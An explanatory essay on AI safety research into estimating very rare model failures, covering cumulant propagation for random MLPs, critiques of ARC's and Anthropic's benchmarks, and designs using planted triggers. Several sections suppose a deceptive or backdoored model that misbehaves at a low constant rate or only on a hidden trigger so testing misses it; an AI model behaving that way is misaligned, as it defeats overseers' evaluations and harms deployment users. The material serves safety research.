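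Matching the accuracy of sampling would not be enough for rare events. With 65,536 samples and a true probability of 10⁻⁹, sampling has a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, 120 times the probability itself. An estimator that always answered zero would have an error of only 10⁻⁹ and easily meet the standard. ARC hopes that an estimator good enough to match sampling on every network, however unstructured, would do far better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of exploitable structure. The example with three conditions shows how that could happen, but the principle doesn't guarantee it.

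### Estimating a random network without running it

ARC began with networks with random weights because they have no learned structure to explain. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) contains the main result so far. (The lead author is Wilson Wu, not the Gabriel Wu of the 2024 benchmark.) An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simpler network than a transformer. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed function to each result, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The width n is the number of neurons per layer. The task is to calculate one particular network's average output over inputs drawn independently from a standard normal distribution.

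The method, cumulant propagation, describes the activations at each layer with numbers called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of order three and above measure how far a distribution departs from a normal one, for which they are all zero. The third cumulant of a single neuron, for example, measures how lopsided its distribution is. Christiano and colleagues proposed cumulant propagation in 2022, and the new paper adds the details that make it accurate enough to compete with sampling. It works as follows:

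1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. The means are 0, the variances are 1, and all the others are 0.
2. Update the cumulants for the multiplication by the weight matrix W. This step is exact. A mean vector μ becomes Wμ, for example, and a covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ.
3. Estimate the cumulants after the ReLU from those before it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, multiply by the final weight matrix, and report the mean of the output.

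The approximation is in step 3. The version that tracks cumulants up to order two treats the activations before the ReLU as normally distributed. If a neuron has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, its output after the ReLU has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. To get the covariance of two neurons after the ReLU, the method multiplies their covariance before the ReLU by each neuron's probability of being positive. For two such neurons with a covariance of 0.1, the result is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025. The exact answer for normal variables is a series that begins with this term, and the next term adds about 0.0008.

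Wide networks suit this method for two reasons. Each neuron adds up many random contributions, so by the central limit theorem its distribution is close to normal and the higher cumulants are small. Covariances between different neurons are also small, typically around 1/√n, so the later terms of the series hardly matter. A neuron's variance, however, does not shrink with width, and the method has to calculate it separately. When Wu and colleagues removed this separate calculation and a related adjustment, the error stopped falling with width.

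Tracking cumulants up to a higher order K is more accurate but takes more computation. For a network of width n, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ, while the number of cumulants of order K grows roughly as nᴷ. At a width of 256, there are nearly 17 million cumulants of order three and 4.3 billion of order four, although many are duplicates and a compressed representation reduces the work further.

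### Where this beats sampling

Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed depth and large enough width, their best method needs about n times fewer operations than sampling to reach the same squared error, if that error is small. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, while most of the experiments use ReLU. At a width of 256, the best versions did about 1,000 times better than sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times better with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. The error appears to grow as the depth to the power of K, whereas depth doesn't affect the accuracy of sampling. The method also has problems with narrow networks, where tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse.

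These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a 2026 summary of the paper, reports that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised the code.

To test their method on rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that returns 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is the probability of exceeding 3. They used networks with a width of 256 and three ReLU layers, and tracked cumulants up to order three. They compared the results with sampling that used a similar number of operations, enough for 5,695 samples. Sampling does worse than guessing zero at probabilities below about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. At probabilities 100 times lower, the new method still had a relative error of less than 30%. It beat every baseline down to probabilities of roughly 2 ×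 10⁻⁸, below which no method did significantly better than guessing zero.

Two of the baselines estimated cumulants from samples and then extrapolated. One fitted a normal distribution, much like ARC's Gaussian logit difference, and the other also used the third cumulant, which reflects the distribution's skew. The second did better, and cumulant propagation did better still, so most of the gain comes from including skew and measuring it accurately.

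A small skewness can greatly change the estimated tail probability. If the input to the threshold has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.6, then 3 is five standard deviations above the mean, and a normal curve gives a probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ of exceeding 3. Correcting for a skewness of 0.1 with the third cumulant alone raises this to 8.8 × 10⁻⁷, while correcting for a skewness of −0.1 makes the estimate negative. Such corrections are reliable only while they are small, which is probably one reason the method fails further into the tail.

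These errors aren't comparable with the scores on ARC's 2024 benchmark. The relative error here is based on squared error, so an estimate ten times too low counts as a 90% error and one ten times too high as a 900% error. The benchmark's Itakura–Saito loss penalizes the underestimate more.

The baselines also leave out importance sampling, which did best on the 2024 benchmark. A gradient search could probably find inputs that push the output of a small random network above 3, so importance sampling might do well on these events. The rare-event experiment doesn't test whether a mechanistic method can outperform all sampling methods. When a listener asked whether "random sampling" in the principle includes importance sampling, Hilton said that the strongest forms of the conjecture require a mechanistic method to outperform them all.

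### Why training breaks the method

Cumulant propagation relies on high-order cumulants being small enough to ignore. This holds on average for random weights, but training selects weights for what they do, which can make particular high-order cumulants large. ARC didn't expect the method to work even for a network with two layers of weights where only the second is trained.

Suppose training has produced ten neurons whose values are always +1 or −1. Any nine of them look like independent coin flips, but the product of all ten is always +1. If the model misbehaves only when the product is −1, the true probability is zero. An estimator that tracks cumulants up to order nine would treat the ten neurons as independent and give an estimate of 50%. Correcting this would require the order-ten cumulant that links them all. A layer with 256 neurons has about 10²⁴ entries of that order, which is too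 many to track, so the estimator would need a way to pick out the one that matters.

ARC therefore wants to give the estimator "advice" about which high-order cumulants to track and to update this advice after every training step. It compares this to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and the update as the inductive step. One idea is to describe the trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, which would amount to compressing them. ARC doesn't think this works quite as stated, because if a network began by computing a one-way function of its own weights, compressing the weights might miss the structure of the result.

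In 2025, ARC described partial progress on trained networks. For the network with a trained second layer, ARC had worked out what the advice should contain if the hidden layer is very wide. The estimator then has to sum an infinite series based on that advice, and ARC could do this by brute force only if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input. In a 2026 post, ARC says it hopes to handle powerful models in a similar way, by detecting structure as training adds it, turning it into advice, and giving this to a mechanistic estimator. The public contest in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, which offers at least $100,000 in prizes, still uses random networks.

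If the method extended to trained networks, developers could train directly against its estimates. Ordinary training may never sample a very rare failure, and so may never penalize it, but an estimate that includes the failure would penalize it from the start. Wu and colleagues tried this on a small scale, using their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. It worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. One possible reason is that the network stops being random as it learns. Another is that the estimates have systematic errors, while random sampling errors partly cancel over many steps.

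A useful estimator would also have to handle much more than one pass through a network. Hilton agreed with a listener that it would have to cover repeated token sampling, and perhaps programs the model runs along the way, and that this sounds "scarily ambitious". This is one reason ARC studies the problem in theory, with examples from number theory and cryptography as well as neural networks.

*Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post by ARC's executive director, describes the plan as two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation. The director considers this very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained almost every surprising regularity. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than producing the behaviour, so a search comparable to training could find it. The director puts the odds of this at less than 50-50,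 and gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. If the plan is going to fail, the director sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

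## Does the success of simple methods show that the tasks have lost the worst case?

Search did best under ARC's own scoring, and in most of Anthropic's tests a straight line through ten points beat a curve fitted to all the data. A sceptic could take this as a sign that the tasks have little to do with catastrophic failures:

1. To estimate the probability of a catastrophe, a tester needs a method that works when nobody can find an input that causes it.
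2. If a search-based estimator does well on a task, such inputs were there to be found.
3. Every target token in ARC's benchmark came up at least five times in 4.3 billion random inputs, and Jones and colleagues drew their evaluation and deployment queries from the same source.
4. Scores on these tasks therefore don't measure the ability that the tester needs.

The conclusion is mostly right, but some of the claims supporting it are too broad. It also doesn't follow that the tasks once contained the worst case and then lost it.

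### Failures that come from volume alone

Some serious failures are easy to find. A tester may need to work without examples if a model fails only in a particular situation, like the one in Hilton's talk whose behavior changes once it infers that the year is 2032. But Jones and colleagues argue that a test can miss failures purely because deployment involves so many more queries, even if they are of the same kind. Suppose that, 9,999 times out of 10,000, a model refuses to explain how to make a dangerous chemical. The failure isn't hidden, and other queries probably come close to causing it, so extending the trend among these near misses is a sensible way to estimate the risk.

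For this kind of failure, a forecast may be more useful than a search. Jones and colleagues note that an optimizer can find failures so rare that they would never come up in practice. It can also miss failures because it searches over the wrong kind of attack or gets stuck. Their forecasts also depend on assumptions, and they suggest weighing the two sets of assumptions against each other when deciding whether to deploy a model.

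The Alignment Research Center points out that even a deceptive model wouldn't have to recognise that it has been deployed in order to fail there, because it typically spends more time in deployment than in training. It could misbehave at a low, constant rate. At 10⁻⁹ per query, it would have a 1% chance of misbehaving during ten million training queries, and would misbehave about ten times in ten billion deployment queries.

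Whether a simple method could detect this depends on where the randomness comes from. If it comes from token sampling, every query has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁹, and a tester who knows what the bad response looks like could calculate its probability from the logits with only a few queries. But if the model's choice depends on a scrambled function of the query's exact wording, one query in a billion always produces the bad response and the rest provide no evidence of this.

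### How findable ARC's targets were

Whether somebody can find an input depends on how much computation they have. Searches often returned zero on targets where ARC's much larger reference runs had found positive examples. In those cases the estimator had no positive examples, which is a limited version of the situation the sceptic cares about. Scoring the methods only on targets where both ITGIS and MHIS found nothing would isolate those cases.

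A good score on those targets would still be weak evidence about catastrophes. ITGIS and MHIS are fairly simple searches, and a better one might find examples for most of the targets they missed. The selection of targets also excludes the hardest candidates. On the hex distribution, the four-layer model had only 135 tokens with reference probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, out of a vocabulary of 48,262, so Wu and Hilton used all of them. Most other tokens probably came up too rarely to qualify, or never. If the model outputs one of these only after a very unusual combination of characters, that token would be a better stand-in for a hidden failure, but nobody knows its probability.

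The search methods were also far from perfect on the targets they did get. When Wu and Hilton repeated their comparison using squared error in log probability, the better search method removed between 54% and 66% of the constant guess's error, depending on the model. Its estimates were typically off by a factor of four to six, even after the fitted correction. If the benchmark tested only whether positive examples exist, the scores should be much better.

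Anthropic's tests don't involve a search of this kind. In many of them, no evaluation query was likely to produce the behaviour, so the forecast was made without a clear positive example. But there were always near misses to use, and a hidden trigger might not produce any.

### How simple the winning methods were

The simplest methods did badly, so it is misleading to say that simple methods won. On the same logarithmic measure, fitting a bell curve to logit differences gave only about 10% less error than the constant guess. Anthropic's log-normal baseline was usually worse than the straight line, and much worse for behaviour frequency.

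Wu and Hilton also tuned the winning search methods, trying nine temperatures for each method on every combination of model and input distribution. The best temperature for ITGIS ranged from 0.3 to 5. They chose the temperatures using 100 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, and think that more tuning, for example on rarer tokens, would have moderately improved the results.

The winning methods don't require anyone to understand how the model produces the rare output, and they all use more common events to set their parameters. ITGIS and MHIS get their temperatures from more common tokens, and Anthropic's line gets its slope from queries that appeared in the evaluation. This is reasonable if the rare events have much the same causes as the common ones. They probably did on ARC's tasks, since the targets were arbitrary tokens that happened to be unusual. In a model with a hidden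 trigger, the causes would be different, and a temperature or slope that suits common events might be useless.

### What ARC claimed for the tasks

Wu and Hilton used their tasks to test whether an estimator could work with far less computation than brute force, and never presented them as a faithful model of catastrophe. They acknowledged the limits of single-token outputs and independent inputs from the start, and gave the hash function as a case where search fails. The tasks therefore arguably never included the worst case.

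Others have made similar criticisms. Jones and colleagues describe ARC's problem as predicting one specific token under a synthetic distribution of prompts, and contrast it with their own forecasts of more general behaviours. Parulekar and Liu object to the scoring and the small models, but keep the same tasks.

Wu and Hilton were excited about low probability estimation as a concrete problem that might require a method to use the model's internal activations. Disappointingly for ARC, getting the best corrected score on these tasks didn't require that. Hilton said in his talk that the team still had theoretical reasons to expect methods that use the model's internals to do better eventually, so it went back to simpler networks.

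That response is consistent with what ARC said about the tasks' limits. But if a win for search is little evidence about catastrophes because the targets were findable, a win for QLD would have been little evidence too, because QLD might have won just because the two parts of the activations happened to be nearly independent for ordinary rare tokens. Researchers who want evidence that activation-based methods can handle hidden failures need tasks on which a loss would count against those methods.

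### Can anyone check a probability that sampling can't reach?

Such tasks are hard to build because somebody has to know the right answers. ARC got its answers by sampling, which can measure the probability of an event only by producing examples of it. So somebody has already found positive examples for every target with a sampled reference value.

More computation moves this limit but doesn't remove it. Measuring a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ to within 15% would take about 4.4 × 10¹⁶ runs, ten million times as many as ARC used for each pair of model and input distribution. The limit is much tighter for large models. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated deployments were small enough to have served as evaluation sets.

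An event can be common enough to measure by sampling and still be very hard to search for, which makes this dilemma less severe. In the hash example with 29 leading zeros, four billion random inputs would produce about eight positive examples, while a clever search with 65,536 tries would almost certainly produce none. ARC could therefore have included targets on which search fails without changing its reference runs. It didn't, because it picked targets at random from tokens that the models already produced.

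When an event is too rare to sample, a proof can sometimes bound its probability. Nazeri and colleagues' tree search gives lower bounds as small as 10⁻¹⁴, and any estimate below such a bound is too low. But a benchmark built only on lower bounds would reward overestimates, so it would also need cases with known upper bounds.

### Planted triggers

A benchmark designer could instead train a model to produce the target event under a condition that only the designer knows. Suppose the inputs have independent tokens, as in ARC's tasks, and the designer picks three positions and one word for each. If each word appears in its position on one input in 1,000, all three appear together with probability 10⁻⁹. The designer trains the model to output the target token whenever all three appear, then gives the estimators the model but not the words.

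The true probability has two parts:

p = Pr[trigger] · Pr[target | trigger] + Pr[no trigger] · Pr[target | no trigger].

The first part is easy to measure because the designer can insert the three words into as many random inputs as needed. If the model outputs the target on 9,700 of 10,000 such inputs, this part is 9.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, with an error well below 1%.

The second part is the chance that the model outputs the target for some other reason, which the designer has no shortcut for measuring. If 4.3 billion ordinary inputs produce no such cases, the 95% upper bound on this chance is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The total is then between roughly 1 × 10⁻⁹ and 1.7 × 10⁻⁹, which is accurate enough for a benchmark. With six trigger words instead of three, the first part falls to about 10⁻¹⁸, but the bound on the second part stays the same. The designer then couldn't tell whether an estimate of 10⁻¹² was exactly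 right or a million times too high.

A benchmark could avoid this problem by scoring comparisons instead of probabilities. The designer could train a hundred models, plant a trigger in half of them, and check whether an estimator gives higher probabilities to those. This needs no reference probabilities. It also resembles what ARC proposes to do with low probability estimation, which is to tell a deceptive model from a benign one by a large gap between their probabilities of catastrophe. However, an estimator could do well by detecting a side effect of planting the trigger, such as unusually large weights, so the designer would have to give the other models similar training without a trigger.

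The designer also has to make the trigger hard to find by search. If each trigger word raises the target's logit a little, a gradient-based search will find the words one at a time. Training the model to behave normally when only one or two of the words are present might prevent this. But a trigger based on a cryptographic hash could be too hard for any method to find. Hilton accepts that an estimator may be unable to detect a backdoor unless somebody points it out, so a benchmark full of such triggers would show only that the task is impossible without help.

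ARC's preferred form of help is an explanation built up during training. In the "train and explain" version of its conjecture, the algorithm that writes the explanation receives the same random seed as the training algorithm, so it can follow every step. A benchmark could similarly release the full training record. But if the designer planted the trigger by training on examples of it, those examples would be in the record, and a search method could start from them. A fair test of ARC's idea would need a trigger that emerges from training without appearing in the data. For example, a document from 2032 might trigger the behavior in a model that had never seen one. Producing such a trigger on purpose seems much harder than planting one through examples.

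### Probabilities known by construction

A designer who builds the network by hand can know the answer without any sampling. The Alignment Research Center discusses a useful type of example, in which a model acts catastrophically whenever its input satisfies a logical formula. The formula is a list of clauses about true-or-false variables. Each clause assigns a value to each of three variables and is satisfied if at least one of them has its assigned value. The formula is satisfied if every clause is.

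A random input violates a clause with three different variables with probability 1/8, because all three must have the wrong value. If the clauses were independent, the input would satisfy a formula with C clauses with probability (7/8)ᶜ. For one formula with three clauses and five variables, this gives 67%, but the true figure is 62.5% (20 of 32 inputs) because no two of its clauses can fail at the same time. Across random formulas, such errors cancel, and the average probability is exactly (7/8)ᶜ. This average is about 10⁻⁹ with 155 clauses and about 10⁻²⁰ with 345, far too small to estimate by sampling.

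The number of variables barely affects the event's average probability, but it largely determines whether anyone can find a satisfying input. With 345 clauses and 1,000 variables, the clauses seldom interfere with one another, and standard software finds a satisfying input almost immediately. With 345 clauses and 40 variables, there are only about 10¹² possible inputs, so nearly every formula has no satisfying input. The average probability is still 10⁻²⁰ because at most about one formula in 90 million has a satisfying input, and a random input satisfies such a formula with probability at least 9 × 10⁻¹³.

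A reasonable estimate can differ from the true probability, which raises the question of which one counts as the correct answer. The Alignment Research Center gives a simpler case in which a function has N possible inputs. Half of such functions never return 1, the other half return 1 on exactly one input, and nobody can feasibly tell which kind a given function is. The true probability that a random input returns 1 is either zero or 1/N. The reasonable estimate is 1/(2N), or 5 × 10⁻¹³ if N is 10¹², even though this is not the true probability for any of the functions.

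ARC's benchmark could not score this case as it stands, because the Itakura–Saito loss is infinite whenever the true probability is zero, whatever the estimate. Removing the terms that depend only on the true probability leaves

p/p-hat + ln(p-hat).

The average penalty over many such functions is lowest at p-hat = 1/(2N), so an estimator would do best by giving this reasonable answer. An estimator that reported zero after a failed search would get an infinite penalty on the first function with a hidden input.

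Some constructed networks have a target event with a probability of zero, so they would test for overestimates. In another of the Alignment Research Center's examples, the first layer calculates a complicated yes-or-no function of the input and passes on both the input and the answer. The second layer calculates the same function again and compares the two answers. They always match, so if the target event is a mismatch, its probability is zero. But a method that describes each layer's activations separately, and can't represent the function, treats the two answers as independent coin flips and estimates 50%. ARC's 2024 benchmark has no zero-probability targets, so it can't penalize an estimator for mistakes like this.

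The weakness of hand-built networks is that they contain only the structure their designer put there. The Alignment Research Center notes that (7/8)ᶜ is a sensible estimate for a random formula but a terrible one for a formula that training selected because many inputs satisfy it. Estimating the probability of catastrophe in a trained network as if the network were random would fail for the same reason. Success on constructed cases would show that an estimator can work without positive examples, but not whether it can do so on a trained language model.

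### What a win for search adds to training

ARC has another reason to care which kind of method works better. A developer who can estimate the probability of a bad output can train the model to lower that estimate. Wu and Hilton argue that for importance sampling, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training. The estimate is a weighted count of the positive examples the search found, so the only way to reduce it is to change the model's behaviour on inputs like those. If the search found none, the estimate is already zero and there is nothing to train on.

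Suppose the bad output occurs on two inputs, AAAA with probability 10⁻⁸ and BBBB with probability 8.1 × 10⁻⁷, and the search finds only AAAA. Training on AAAA reduces the estimate from 10⁻⁸ to zero, but the true probability falls by only about 1%. Wu and Hilton cite evidence that this is a practical problem, since training against one method of searching for bad inputs generally protects only weakly against others.

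An activation-based estimate can be positive even when no sampled input produces the bad output, so training could still reduce it. With QLD, for example, training could move the model's activations so that fewer recombined vectors produce the target token. Wu and Hilton note that gradient descent would work if the estimate were a differentiable function of the model's parameters. QLD's estimate is a count, so a developer would first need a differentiable version of it.

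This kind of training is closely related to latent adversarial training, which looks for small changes to a model's internal activations that cause a bad output and then trains the model to resist them. It doesn't require an input that produces those activations. The Alignment Research Center compares it to sampling from a model of the activations that consists of the observed values plus random noise. A good activation-based estimator would add a measure of how likely the dangerous activations are, so that training could concentrate on those that matter most.

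Training against a poor estimator could make things worse. Some of QLD's recombined activations could probably never arise from a real input, so training against them would be wasted effort. A more serious risk is that training could lower the estimate without lowering the true probability. QLD treats two parts of the activations as independent, so if training left the bad output only on inputs where both parts are extreme together, its estimate could be thousands of times too low. Training would have removed some of the failures, but the developer would need a separate method to notice the rest.

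Hilton acknowledged that search can still be useful for measuring risk, though he would probably want to tie further work on it to a more concrete application. But a better search method mainly improves a form of training that developers already have, so search's win on the benchmark did little to change ARC's priorities.

### From an ordinary distribution to an adversarial one

Even if an estimator could get every probability right without positive examples, it would still be unclear what a probability under ordinary inputs implies about inputs chosen to cause harm. Hilton replied that adversarial training faces the same difficulty.

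The Alignment Research Center's theory post suggests treating a red team as a random process that produces inputs, and asking how likely that process is to find a catastrophic one. The input distribution is then already adversarial. Suppose each attempt by the red team has a one-in-a-million chance of success. A thousand attempts will probably all fail, but attackers who use similar methods and make ten million attempts can expect about ten successes. An estimate of the red team's success rate would reveal this risk even if the red team found nothing.

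The misuse tests by Jones and colleagues have this form, because a language model wrote the queries to extract dangerous information. But their simulated attackers don't adapt. If an attacker changes tactics after each refusal, the queries no longer come from the original distribution, so neither the forecast nor the red team's success rate applies.

To deal with that, Hilton expects testers to optimize the input distribution as well as estimate probabilities under it. ARC outlines a training scheme along these lines, in which one process adjusts the distribution to make catastrophe more likely while another adjusts the model to make it less likely. The distribution can stay broad, so testers don't have to be able to identify a catastrophic input in it. The estimator would have to stay accurate as the distribution shifts towards the inputs the model handles worst.

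ARC's benchmark doesn't test whether a small probability under one distribution can indicate a large one under another, because its eight distributions are fixed and it scores each estimate on the same distribution the estimator received. A benchmark could test this by giving estimators several models and one broad distribution, then measuring how often each model fails on a narrower set of inputs withheld from the estimators. If the models with the highest estimates also failed most often on the withheld inputs, that would be direct evidence that a small probability can indicate a large one elsewhere.
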